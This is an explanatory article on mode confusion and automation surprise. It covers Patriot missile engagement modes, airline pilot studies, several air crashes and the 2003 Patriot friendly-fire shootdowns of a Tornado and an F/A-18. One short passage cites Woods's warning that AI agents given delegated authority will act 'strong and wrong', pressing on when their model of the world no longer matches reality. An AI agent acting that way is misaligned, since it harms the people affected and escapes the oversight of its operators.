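# Automation surprises and mode confusion in weapon and defense systems

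## Operating modes in weapon systems

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which setting a machine is in, or about how the machine behaves in that setting. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, first examined it in simple devices such as word processors and later in aircraft cockpits. Many air defense systems, naval guns and armed drones also behave differently depending on a switch or menu choice, so a crew that is wrong about the setting can fire unintentionally or fail to fire when it needs to.

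Cruise control is an everyday example. A driver sets it to 65 miles per hour on a highway, then presses the accelerator and drives at 75 for ten minutes. At an exit ramp, the driver lifts off the pedal and expects the car to coast down. It slows to 65 and stays there because cruise control is still on. The car is working correctly, but the driver has acted as if it were under manual control.

A mode is a setting or state of a system that determines how it behaves and what a given command does. The driver on the ramp made a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the operator assumes but is wrong in the actual one. The driver lacked mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active, what the system is doing in it, and what will change it next. The car's failure to slow was an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect or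 fails to do something the operator did expect. A broken part can also cause a surprise, with no mode involved. Mode confusion can last for hours before it causes any harm.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for mode errors, which is to "change the rules" so that the same thing works differently in different modes. A word processor acts only on its user's input, so the user must do something before a mode error can happen. Automated systems carry out long sequences unaided, and some also make indirect mode changes, which the operator did not directly select. For instance, a system may switch modes because it has reached a preset target or because a protective function has activated. Drawing on their work with airline pilots, Sarter and Woods argue that such systems add errors of omission to the older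 errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to step in because the mode they believe is active doesn't require it.

Blame is hard to assign in these cases. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a breakdown of person and machine together, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a device that interprets the same input differently in different settings. An operator can also identify the active mode correctly and still be confused about it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists difficulty in understanding how the current mode behaves and difficulty in prediction as sources of confusion, in addition to misreading the mode.

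### From detection to launch

The U.S. Army's Patriot, for example, is a surface-to-air missile system that entered service in 1984. Its crew works at consoles in an engagement control station, which is connected to a radar and launchers. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense gives the general sequence of steps for such systems: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

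Detection means only that a sensor has picked up an object of possible military interest. The system then opens a track, which is its record of that object, with a number, position, speed and assigned identity. Next, classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Identification, which determines whose it is, is formally a separate step but depends partly on classification. Ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight path, and the U.S. Army generally treats anything on such a path as hostile. If the computer wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, the aircraft is therefore likely to be identified as hostile.

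One way to identify an aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. *FM 44-46*, an Army manual covering the shoulder-fired Stinger missile, describes the procedure. The gunner presses a switch to send a query in Mode 4, an encrypted military code. ("Mode" here means a type of query, not a mode of operation.) If the correct reply does not come back, the equipment automatically sends another query in Mode 3, which is less secure. A Mode 3 reply produces a 1.5-second beep, meaning "possible friend". A wrong reply or none at all produces a string of short beeps, meaning "unknown" rather than "hostile". If the gunner hears no tone, the IFF equipment is defective or unplugged.

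A person or the system then has to decide whether to engage. Threat evaluation determines what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, and weapons assignment selects the launcher and missile. In a Patriot crew, the tactical control officer identifies tracks and makes the engagement decision, while the tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT (Bertuccelli, 2004), gives rough times of 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. One of the Iraqi missiles it lists had a total flight time of three to four minutes.

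A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but whether crews must try to do so depends on the exact wording of the order. "Hold fire," the emergency order, requires crews to keep missiles already in the air from intercepting if technically possible. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles in flight continue.

### What the engagement mode changes

The engagement mode determines what a human must do, or refrain from doing, before a weapon fires. Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares an engagement but does not fire unless an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires on targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. The table compares these modes with manual control, in which people perform most or all of the task. Patriot has no manual engagement mode, so the manual column describes a generic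 older system.

| Step | Manual control | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Operator works from the radar picture | System | System |
| Classify | Operator | System; crew can question the result | System; crew can question the result |
| Identify, including IFF | Operator sends the query and judges the answer | System or crew, depending on a separate identification setting | System or crew, depending on a separate identification setting |
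| Authorize | Operator decides | Operator must approve, or nothing launches | Launch goes ahead unless an operator halts it |
| Fire | Operator | System, after approval | System |
| Abort in flight | Operator, if the missile allows it | Operator | Operator |

The two Patriot columns differ in substance in only one row, which covers what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew waits for better information about a doubtful track, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. A crew that wrongly believes the system is in semi-automatic mode will therefore allow a launch by waiting, even though it meant to be cautious. If the crew instead wrongly believes the system is in automatic mode, it will wait for a launch that never comes while the incoming missile gets through.

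Patriot has an automatic mode partly by accident, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). A contractor's engineer told Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defense systems, that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot has to deal with every type of airborne threat from very low to high altitude, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997). It also shares that airspace with many things it should not hit. Hawley and colleagues found the automatic logic too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and in its first guidance the Army told units not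 to use it.

Ballistic missiles strengthened the case for automatic operation because they leave too little time for a person to work through each step. Even Hawley, who is unenthusiastic about automation, accepts it against a mass missile attack. But by his account, Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic. A crew that faces aircraft and missiles on the same day therefore has good reasons to use each mode, and has to remember which one is active.

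### Settings that combine

A Patriot system's behavior depends on its launcher status as well as its engagement mode. Launchers can be in standby or ready status, and a launcher in standby will not fire in any engagement mode. In semi-automatic mode, returning the launchers to ready only prepares them to fire, since an operator still has to approve the shot. In automatic mode, if a qualifying target is already on the screen, the same command is in effect an order to fire. This combination figured in one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

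Other settings also change what commands do. A training setting decides whether pressing the fire button launches a simulated missile or a real one. In a system with several consoles, an input may work only at the console that has control. Sarter and Woods noted that a shared system is hard to follow when one user can change its state without the others' consent, because the effect of the next input may depend on what a colleague did earlier. The state of the sensors matters as well, although nobody selects it. For example, an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence about the aircraft if the IFF set is working, and no evidence if it has failed.

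Two engagement modes, two identification modes (automatic and manual) and two launcher states make eight combinations, and an on/off training setting would double that to sixteen. Displays often show these settings separately, so the crew has to work out their combined effect.

Crews must also work within standing orders, whose names can sound like machine modes. Under "weapons free" a unit may engage anything it has not positively identified as friendly; under "weapons tight" it may fire only on targets identified as hostile. A crew may therefore fire on a target that the IFF set reports as "unknown" under weapons free, but not under weapons tight. The U.S. Army manual also defines "weapons hold" and "engage hold", which differ from each other and from "hold fire". "Weapons hold" restricts a unit to firing in self-defense or on specific orders from above. "Engage hold" prevents automatic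 engagement of a single target, though missiles already in flight continue to intercept. It applies only to Patriot and THAAD, another Army missile defense system, when they are operating in automatic mode.

### Overtrust and equipment faults

Many accidents with automated weapons have causes other than mode confusion. A common one is overtrust, in which the crew knows which mode the system is in and how that mode works, but accepts a wrong classification or recommendation because the machine is usually right. Hawley calls this unwarranted reliance "automation misuse," an established term, and considers it a major contributor to the 2003 shootdowns.

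Equipment faults are a separate problem from mode confusion. In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. According to Flight International (2004), the British inquiry suspected a power failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment, which had seemed to its crew to be working normally. If so, even a Patriot crew that knew exactly which mode its system was in would have received no IFF reply.

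One way to distinguish mode confusion from overtrust and equipment failure is to ask whether the crew would have acted differently if someone had told them, a minute before the event, which mode the system was in and what it would do next. If so, mode confusion is a good explanation. A crew that overtrusted the system would have acted the same way, and the information would not have fixed a faulty transponder. The test requires evidence of what people believed at the time, which is often the hardest thing to get. It also sometimes gives mixed results, because one failure can contribute to another. A faulty sensor can create a false track, which a trusting crew then accepts. Long periods of successful operation also make operators complacent and less likely to check anything, including the mode.

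### Loops and the word "autonomous"

Debates about automated weapons rely heavily on the terms "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop". Hawley defines in-the-loop control as control in which humans retain selected key functions and make all or most decisions. He uses on-the-loop control as another name for supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors the automation and intervenes when needed. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is in-the-loop and its automatic mode is on-the-loop. Bertuccelli makes the same distinction with the management terms "by consent" and "by exception".

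These phrases describe how a mode is designed to work, not what the crew believes the system is doing. A crew that thinks the system is in semi-automatic mode when it is in automatic is on the loop by design, but it is not supervising, because it sees no reason to use its veto. An official could truthfully report that a human had the power to stop a launch even if nobody at the console knew about it. Hawley makes a related complaint that the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" may in practice amount to little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In Hawley's judgment, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its label.

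"Autonomous" is even more confusing because it has two established meanings. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it refers to the machine. Hawley defines autonomy as full control of operations by the system's own algorithms, without human guidance or the ability to intervene. In air defense, it can refer to a firing unit. The U.S. Army distinguishes centralized control, where a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement, from decentralized control, where headquarters monitors and intervenes by exception. A unit begins autonomous operations when it has lost all voice, data link and chat communications with its higher headquarters. Its commander then takes full responsibility for the unit's fire, under the rules and orders already in force.

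Readers can easily confuse the two meanings of "autonomous" in coverage of the Tornado shootdown. Flight International reported that the battery "was operating in autonomous mode" because its communications suite was still in transit from the United States. Here the phrase means that the battery was cut off from outside communications, though it sounds like a computer choosing its own targets. The isolation mattered because it deprived the crew of information that might have corrected a false classification, but it does not reveal the engagement mode. A battery with no link to headquarters can be in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves every shot, and a fully connected battery can be in automatic mode and fire without that approval.

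## The airline pilot studies behind the idea

During the 1980s, computer screens replaced most of the dials in airliner cockpits, and flight management systems took over much of the flying. Pilots type a whole route into the system or set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, with knobs and buttons on a panel. They also select modes, which determine which targets the autopilot and the autothrottle (the device that moves the engine levers) follow. The Boeing 737-300 has at least five ways just to change altitude.

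In 1986 and 1987, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, another of these "glass cockpit" aircraft. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The ratings did not show what the surprises were. Sarter and Woods, then both at Ohio State University, followed up with three studies of 737-300 pilots.

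### Incident reports and training sessions

For the first study, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual incidents. They received 135 replies, a response rate of about 15%, and pilots with incidents to describe may have been more likely to reply. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each problem was, but the descriptions are more useful.

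In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, although the autopilot, the autothrottle and the vertical navigation mode were all on. By the time the pilots worked out why, its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

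Another 28 reports described indirect mode changes, meaning changes that no pilot had commanded. Most involved Vertical Speed mode, in which the system holds a rate of climb or descent the pilot has chosen. If that rate is too high, the airspeed drifts out of its target range, and the system switches itself to Level Change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb or descent can then change sharply although nobody has touched a control. The pilots' reports suggest that these changes were hard to follow on the displays they had.

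Differences between software versions also caused trouble. The airline's aircraft were running three slightly different versions at the time, and an entry format that worked in one aircraft could produce the message "Invalid Entry" in another, often when the crew was short of time.

For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. The crews picked up the basic procedures within the first few sessions, but near the end of the course many pilots still had gaps in their understanding of how the system worked as a whole. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not use when they are needed.

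### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Unusual situations seldom arise in ordinary flying, so for the third study the researchers created them in a training simulator. Twenty pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both second pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had considerable experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their transition from older aircraft. The researchers built known trouble spots into the flight and asked further questions in quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern.

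Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. To start a takeoff in this aircraft, the pilot pushes the engine levers forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then moves the levers to takeoff thrust, and the display shows "N1", the engine speed used as the target. The autothrottle keeps adjusting the levers to meet that target until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, when the display changes to "THR HOLD" (throttle hold). From then on, the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are, and the pilot can move them by hand.

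A pilot who pulls the levers back at 80 knots will cut the thrust. At 40 knots the same movement cuts it only briefly, because the autothrottle is still set to reach takeoff thrust and will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. The correct way to cut thrust therefore depends on the autothrottle's mode, which changes automatically a few seconds into the takeoff.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. They said they would pull the levers back, apply reverse thrust and brake manually. When the researchers asked directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realized they had missed that step. Two pilots were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, "just in case". Four pilots gave the correct answer without prompting, three of them for the right reason. The fourth thought disconnecting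 was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

The pilots only described an aborted takeoff. In a real one, a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and resist. On the other hand, the question specified 40 knots, which hinted that the speed mattered, and pilots would get no such hint in an emergency. The answers show that most of these pilots did not know, or could not recall, what their autothrottle does below 64 knots, but they do not predict how many aborted takeoffs would go wrong.

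Pilots also had trouble leaving approach mode, in which the aircraft follows two radio beams, the localizer and the glideslope, down to the runway. The researchers asked what the pilots would do if air traffic control ordered a turn and a change of altitude after the aircraft had locked on to both beams. Three methods exit the mode at that point: pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retuning a radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode, and five expected another vertical mode to replace it. A crew in the questionnaire study had the same problem on a real approach. They tried two other modes,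 neither of which would engage, and finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.

The researchers also asked pilots to predict what the mode display would show. Five of the 20 expected both "N1" and "THR HOLD" during the takeoff run, twelve mentioned only one, and three could not predict either. Only five knew that the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available below 2,000 feet. Prediction matters because a busy pilot cannot watch the mode display all the time and has to know when to look at it.

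The researchers cut the glideslope signal when the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet on its final descent. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods suggest that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault.

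Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six pilots in transition forgot at least once to engage a mode that would act on a new target they had entered, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. But pilots did not reliably discover the gaps in their knowledge through experience. In the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### Bangalore and Korean Air Lines 007

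In February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 hit the ground short of the runway at Bangalore, and 92 people died. Sarter and Woods explain the crash through a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose. Any altitude limits that the pilots have programmed do not apply in this mode. Open descent is dangerous close to the ground because an aircraft without power can hold its speed only by descending fast.

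A pilot could put the A320 into open descent in three ways:

- by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob
- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called expedite
- by selecting a lower altitude during altitude acquisition, the phase in which the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target and about to level off

Pulling the altitude knob is a deliberate request to descend. Selecting a new altitude feels more like entering a number for later use, but during altitude acquisition it also changed the mode. According to Sarter and Woods, the mode changed this way at Bangalore. They argue that the pilot cannot have realized how close the aircraft was to its old target, so he would have had no reason to expect a mode change or check the display for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines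 at idle.

Both pilots died, so this account of their beliefs is an inference from what the aircraft did. The crew's late discovery that the aircraft was in open descent supports it, since they would already have known the mode if they had chosen it on purpose. Mode confusion explains how the engines came to be at idle better than it explains why neither pilot reacted sooner to the ordinary flight instruments.

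A cockpit mode problem had already contributed to a shootdown. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter destroyed Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, after it had strayed hundreds of kilometers off course and through Soviet airspace. All 269 people aboard died. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, reopened its investigation after Russia released the flight recorders, and concluded in 1993 that the autopilot had held a constant magnetic heading for hours when it should have been following the programmed route. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to the navigation system when the aircraft was too far from the route for the system to capture it. Either way, the crew was wrong about what the autopilot was doing. This error explains the aircraft's position but not the Soviet decision to fire.

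### Why crews lose track

Older autopilots had few modes and could show the active one in a single place. The aircraft that Sarter and Woods studied had many more modes, and each display showed only part of their status. The modes also interact. For example, approach mode will not start a descent unless the pilot has first set a lower altitude on the panel. Eight of the 20 pilots in the simulator engaged it without setting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Some displays also make modes easy to confuse. In one aircraft, pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

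Indirect mode changes make the problem worse, because a pilot can remember every button press and still be wrong about the current mode. The same can happen when the other pilot has made an entry. Sarter and Woods think the risk is greatest when two experienced pilots have developed different ways of using the system, because they will expect different things from it.

The effects of a mistake may also take a long time to appear. Several pilots in the questionnaire study described lowering the aircraft's speed during cruise and assuming the change would also apply to the descent. But the computer kept the descent speed on a separate page, so when the descent began, perhaps an hour or more later, the aircraft sped up instead of slowing down.

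Pilots could overcome some of this with a good mental model of how the system works and what it will do next, but weak feedback keeps them from building one. If the displays do not make clear why the aircraft has done something, the pilot learns little from the experience. Pilots also tend to stick to a few methods they know well, so they seldom run into the parts of the system they have misunderstood. Woods and Sarter later wrote in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak.

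These conditions also explain why automation adds errors of omission to errors of commission. An automated system keeps doing what it was set up to do unless someone intervenes. When Vertical Speed mode gives way to Level Change, for example, the pilot's only error may be failing to notice and step in. According to Sarter and Woods, the crew at Bangalore made an error of commission by selecting the lower altitude at that moment, and an error of omission by leaving the engines at idle during the descent that followed.

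Omissions are hard to catch because there is no action for the operator to review. Woods and Sarter found that crews rarely discovered a misunderstanding from the mode displays. They usually discovered it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

### Strong, silent and hard to direct

Pilots and instructors who spoke to Woods and Sarter described automation that was "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct" when time was short. "Strong" means the system can do a lot on its own authority, and "silent" means the crew can see little of what it is doing or about to do. Each property makes the other more dangerous. A weak system with poor feedback is mostly a nuisance, and operators can supervise a powerful one if they can follow its actions and redirect it easily.

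The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, were extreme cases of automation surprise. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not counter it for long. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew did not know it existed. The term "mode confusion" does not describe these crashes well, because the trouble began with a bad sensor reading, which the pilots could not have discovered from the mode displays.

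Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker have since generalized the warning to other kinds of automation. In the 2025 slide set *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods calls a system "strong and wrong" if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system does what would be right if its model were correct. Woods expects AI agents to misbehave this way as people delegate more authority to them, with larger consequences as the agents become more capable.

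### How often surprises happen in service

*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examines later incidents that American pilots voluntarily reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Among airline crews' reports for 2012, it identifies 234 in which automation did something the pilots did not expect. In 64% of these cases, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially without the crew noticing. When an aircraft left its intended course, air traffic control noticed before the pilots did 63% of the time. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busiest and controllers most often change their instructions.

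Trippe and Mauro could trace the source of 213 surprises. The pilots' own actions led to 66% of them, and in about half of those cases the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. The automatic flight system or other equipment apparently triggered another 24%. Automation surprise is a much broader category than mode confusion. The surprise was an unexpected mode change in only ten reports, although mistaken beliefs about modes probably caused some of the course and altitude deviations too.

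Voluntary reports cannot show how often automation surprises happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Woods and Sarter describe a funnel in which breakdowns between crews and automation show up readily in simulators and occasionally in service, mostly without serious consequences, and a few contribute to accidents. Skilled crews usually catch the problem, and harm tends to require other problems too, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or an unfamiliar situation. By the same reasoning, years without an accident do not show that a weapon crew understands its system's modes.

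### Is it an explanation or a label?

Mode confusion is a claim about what somebody believed, and some researchers distrust such explanations. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors relies on everyday ideas that only look scientific. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to become careless when automation is reliable. They object that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts. They also say that the terms cannot be falsified and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommend focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on how people perform.

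The objection would also apply to mode confusion, although that is not their example. Suppose an investigator says that a crew fired because it was confused about the mode, and the only evidence of confusion is that the crew fired. That explanation restates the outcome. Knowing how events ended also makes the crew's mistake look more obvious than it was. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) regard blaming an accident on human error as a social and psychological judgment, not an objective, technical one.

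Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel and to an earlier critique by Dekker and Woods. They defended three concepts: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you. They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three, and that researchers can measure them through behavior, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, someone may have poor situation awareness and still get a good result. They also rejected the charge that the concepts cannot be falsified.

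Sarter and Woods had anticipated part of the criticism. In 1993 they called situation awareness "just a label" for a variety of mental processes and advised against a long search for the right definition. Their simulator study also withstands Dekker and Hollnagel's objection well. The autothrottle's behavior below 64 knots is a fact about the machine, so the researchers could check each pilot's answer against it. There had been no accident, so hindsight could not bias the result, and the pilots could have proved the researchers wrong by answering correctly. The account of Bangalore is more open to the objection, because the main evidence of what the pilot believed is what happened next.

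Another disagreement is about whose understanding matters. SCSC's *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, the abstract of a talk for a British society of safety engineers, contrasts two models. The first measures an individual's thinking against a norm. The second treats understanding as something that people and equipment build up together as events unfold. With a weapon crew, an investigator using the first model will ask what the person at the trigger believed, while one using the second will also ask what other consoles showed and what the crew members told one another.

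### What carries over to weapons

Weapon systems have several of the features that misled the pilots. Operators share consoles, the effect of a command can depend on a setting someone chose earlier, and some systems act unless a person stops them. Returning Patriot's launchers to ready status in automatic mode resembles selecting a lower altitude at Bangalore. In both cases, a routine input has a much more serious effect because of the system's current state. The U.S. military had access to this research. In 1994, nine years before the Patriot shootdowns, a Defense Department information center published the book by Woods and colleagues, which includes a section on mode error.

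The percentages do not apply to weapon crews, because they describe 20 pilots, one type of aircraft and a flight that the researchers had filled with difficult moments. A flight management system also has many more modes than Patriot's two engagement modes, so a weapon crew has less to memorize. But airline pilots use their automation on every flight, while many weapon crews never fire at a real target and know the automatic mode only from exercises, so they have fewer chances to discover that they have misunderstood it.

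Missile crews also have less time to recover than pilots do. When an aircraft misses its descent point, the crew can see that something is wrong, usually with minutes to spare. A missile crew may see no sign of a problem until the launch, and then has seconds to abort, if the weapon allows that at all. Displays that show the mode beforehand are therefore more important for missiles.

Authority is also more divided in air defense than in an airline cockpit. An airline captain can switch off the autopilot without asking anyone, but an air defense crew may need permission from commanders at a headquarters who cannot see its console. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, describes a dilemma from the wider study of accidents. There is a case for central control where small mishaps can escalate quickly, but when problems arise in complex systems, people on the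 spot who understand the equipment need to make the decisions.

A pilot knows where the aircraft is supposed to go and can compare that with where it is going, but an air defense crew often depends on the system to learn what the target is. Even a crew with perfect mode awareness can therefore trust the system too much, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls automation bias.

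## Patriot in Iraq, 2003

U.S. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The crew that shot down a British Tornado believed an incorrect label on its screen, and the engagement mode probably made no difference. The mode mattered much more in the loss of a U.S. Navy F/A-18, because it caused the battery to fire in response to a routine order.

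The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units in the war and 22 from allied countries. Their job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

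Two of the 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units (18%) were against friendly aircraft. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements (25%), because he includes a U.S. Air Force F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar with a missile after the radar locked on to the aircraft. That battery never fired, so two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot fired on friendly aircraft.

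The risk to any one passing aircraft was tiny, and neither figure measures it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could eventually kill someone. Having so many more friendly flights than missiles also made the screens less trustworthy. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had traveled with a Patriot unit, reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, a missile symbol was far more likely to be false than real, unless something else about the track distinguished it.

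### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Rhys Williams instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

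The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query got no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired.

Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. One of the criteria was a missing IFF reply. The crew may have taken the missing reply as separate confirmation that the target was hostile, but the computer had already used it to classify the track.

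The rules of engagement let the crew fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, so once the computer had labeled the Tornado as one, they had little left to decide. Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practiced on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified it.

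The battery was also short of information. Without its own communications equipment, it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis that looks for missing controls and feedback as well as broken parts, McCarthy (2013) argues that this relay was too slow to check a track in time. McCarthy also points out that the battery could recognize friendly aircraft only with the encrypted Mode 4 query, because it lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The missing data link probably made those codes harder to get.

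The Tornado did not answer the Mode 4 query because of a fault on board, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the aircrew could have used them only if they had known that theirs had failed.

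U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed its rules and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that a British coroner later called Rhys Williams's death "entirely avoidable". Both findings can be true, because the crew could have followed its rules and still killed two people if the rules were bad.

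### The Tornado battery's mode

Accounts differ on which engagement mode the battery was in. In a student presentation hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Bertuccelli notes beside automatic mode that the shootdowns were "believed to be" in it, but gives no evidence. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but it attributes the launch to the crew, which had to decide "whether to engage". That wording fits semi-automatic mode better, though an official might also describe a crew's failure to stop an automatic launch this way.

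The British inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but that word refers only to the battery's isolation from its battalion.

Hawley says the batteries in the later F/A-18 case were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". The phrase suggests that a battery could fire automatically on ballistic missiles while an operator still had to approve shots at other targets, such as an anti-radiation missile. A person therefore most likely fired at the Tornado, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

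Accounts also conflict on how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The longer figure is better supported because it comes from an inquiry into this accident, while Hawley mentions the shorter one in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. Hawley may also have been timing only the last part of the sequence.

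Whichever account is right, overtrust and an equipment fault explain the Tornado's loss better than mode confusion does. If someone had told the crew a minute before the launch which mode was active, the crew would still have believed that a missile was heading for its radar. It would have approved the shot in semi-automatic mode and let it go ahead in automatic mode.

### Standby as a brake

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers in standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before the system engaged a target.

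Automatic mode left operators few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points". Launcher status could still prevent a shot, and the commanders used it as a check on automatic firing. Semi-automatic mode would have given them a more direct check, but according to Hawley it was too slow for ballistic missiles, so the commanders had a reason to keep the system in automatic mode.

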